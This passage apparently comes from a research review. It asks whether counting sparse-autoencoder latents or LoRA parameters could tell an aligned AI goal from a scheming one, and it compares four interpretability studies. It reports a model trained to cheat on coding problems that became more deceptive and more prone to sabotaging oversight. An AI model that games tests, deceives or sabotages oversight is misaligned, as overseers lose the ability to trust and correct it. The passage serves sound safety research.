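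The network apparently produced much the same behavior in another way, as Rajcic and Søgaard would expect. A count based on the first 20 latents describes one implementation. If a goal's complexity means the *smallest* number of latents that could implement it, a count from a single trained network is only an upper limit, and only for the dictionary used.

In all four studies, the final number of latents depended on how the researchers chose to search:

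| Study | Dictionary size | Candidates | Latents selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* | 131,072 | 200 per layer | 10 per model |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | about 2 million | all, by approximation | 100 |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | about 131,000 | 500 | 20 |

### Comparing an intended goal with a scheming one

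None of these studies involves scheming in Carlsmith's sense. The misaligned models mostly misbehave openly, and there is no evidence that they are hiding a long-term goal. The closest case is a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona latent was more active. The latent is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't identify the model's goal.

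Two searches of arXiv for work since June 2025 found no study that counts latents to compare an aligned goal with a scheming one. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, one towards each goal, and compare what changed. Comparing the latents that changed would raise the same problems with dictionaries and cut-offs. Comparing how many parameters each goal needs would be more direct.

One way to do this is low-rank adaptation, the fine-tuning method that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix, and a setting called the rank determines how many parameters the correction has. Researchers could look for the lowest rank at which the model learns each goal. But even at the lowest possible rank, the correction to a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 8,192 parameters, so this method could easily miss a difference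 of 50. The researchers would also have to confirm that each copy had acquired the intended goal, which is hard when a schemer and an aligned model behave alike in training.
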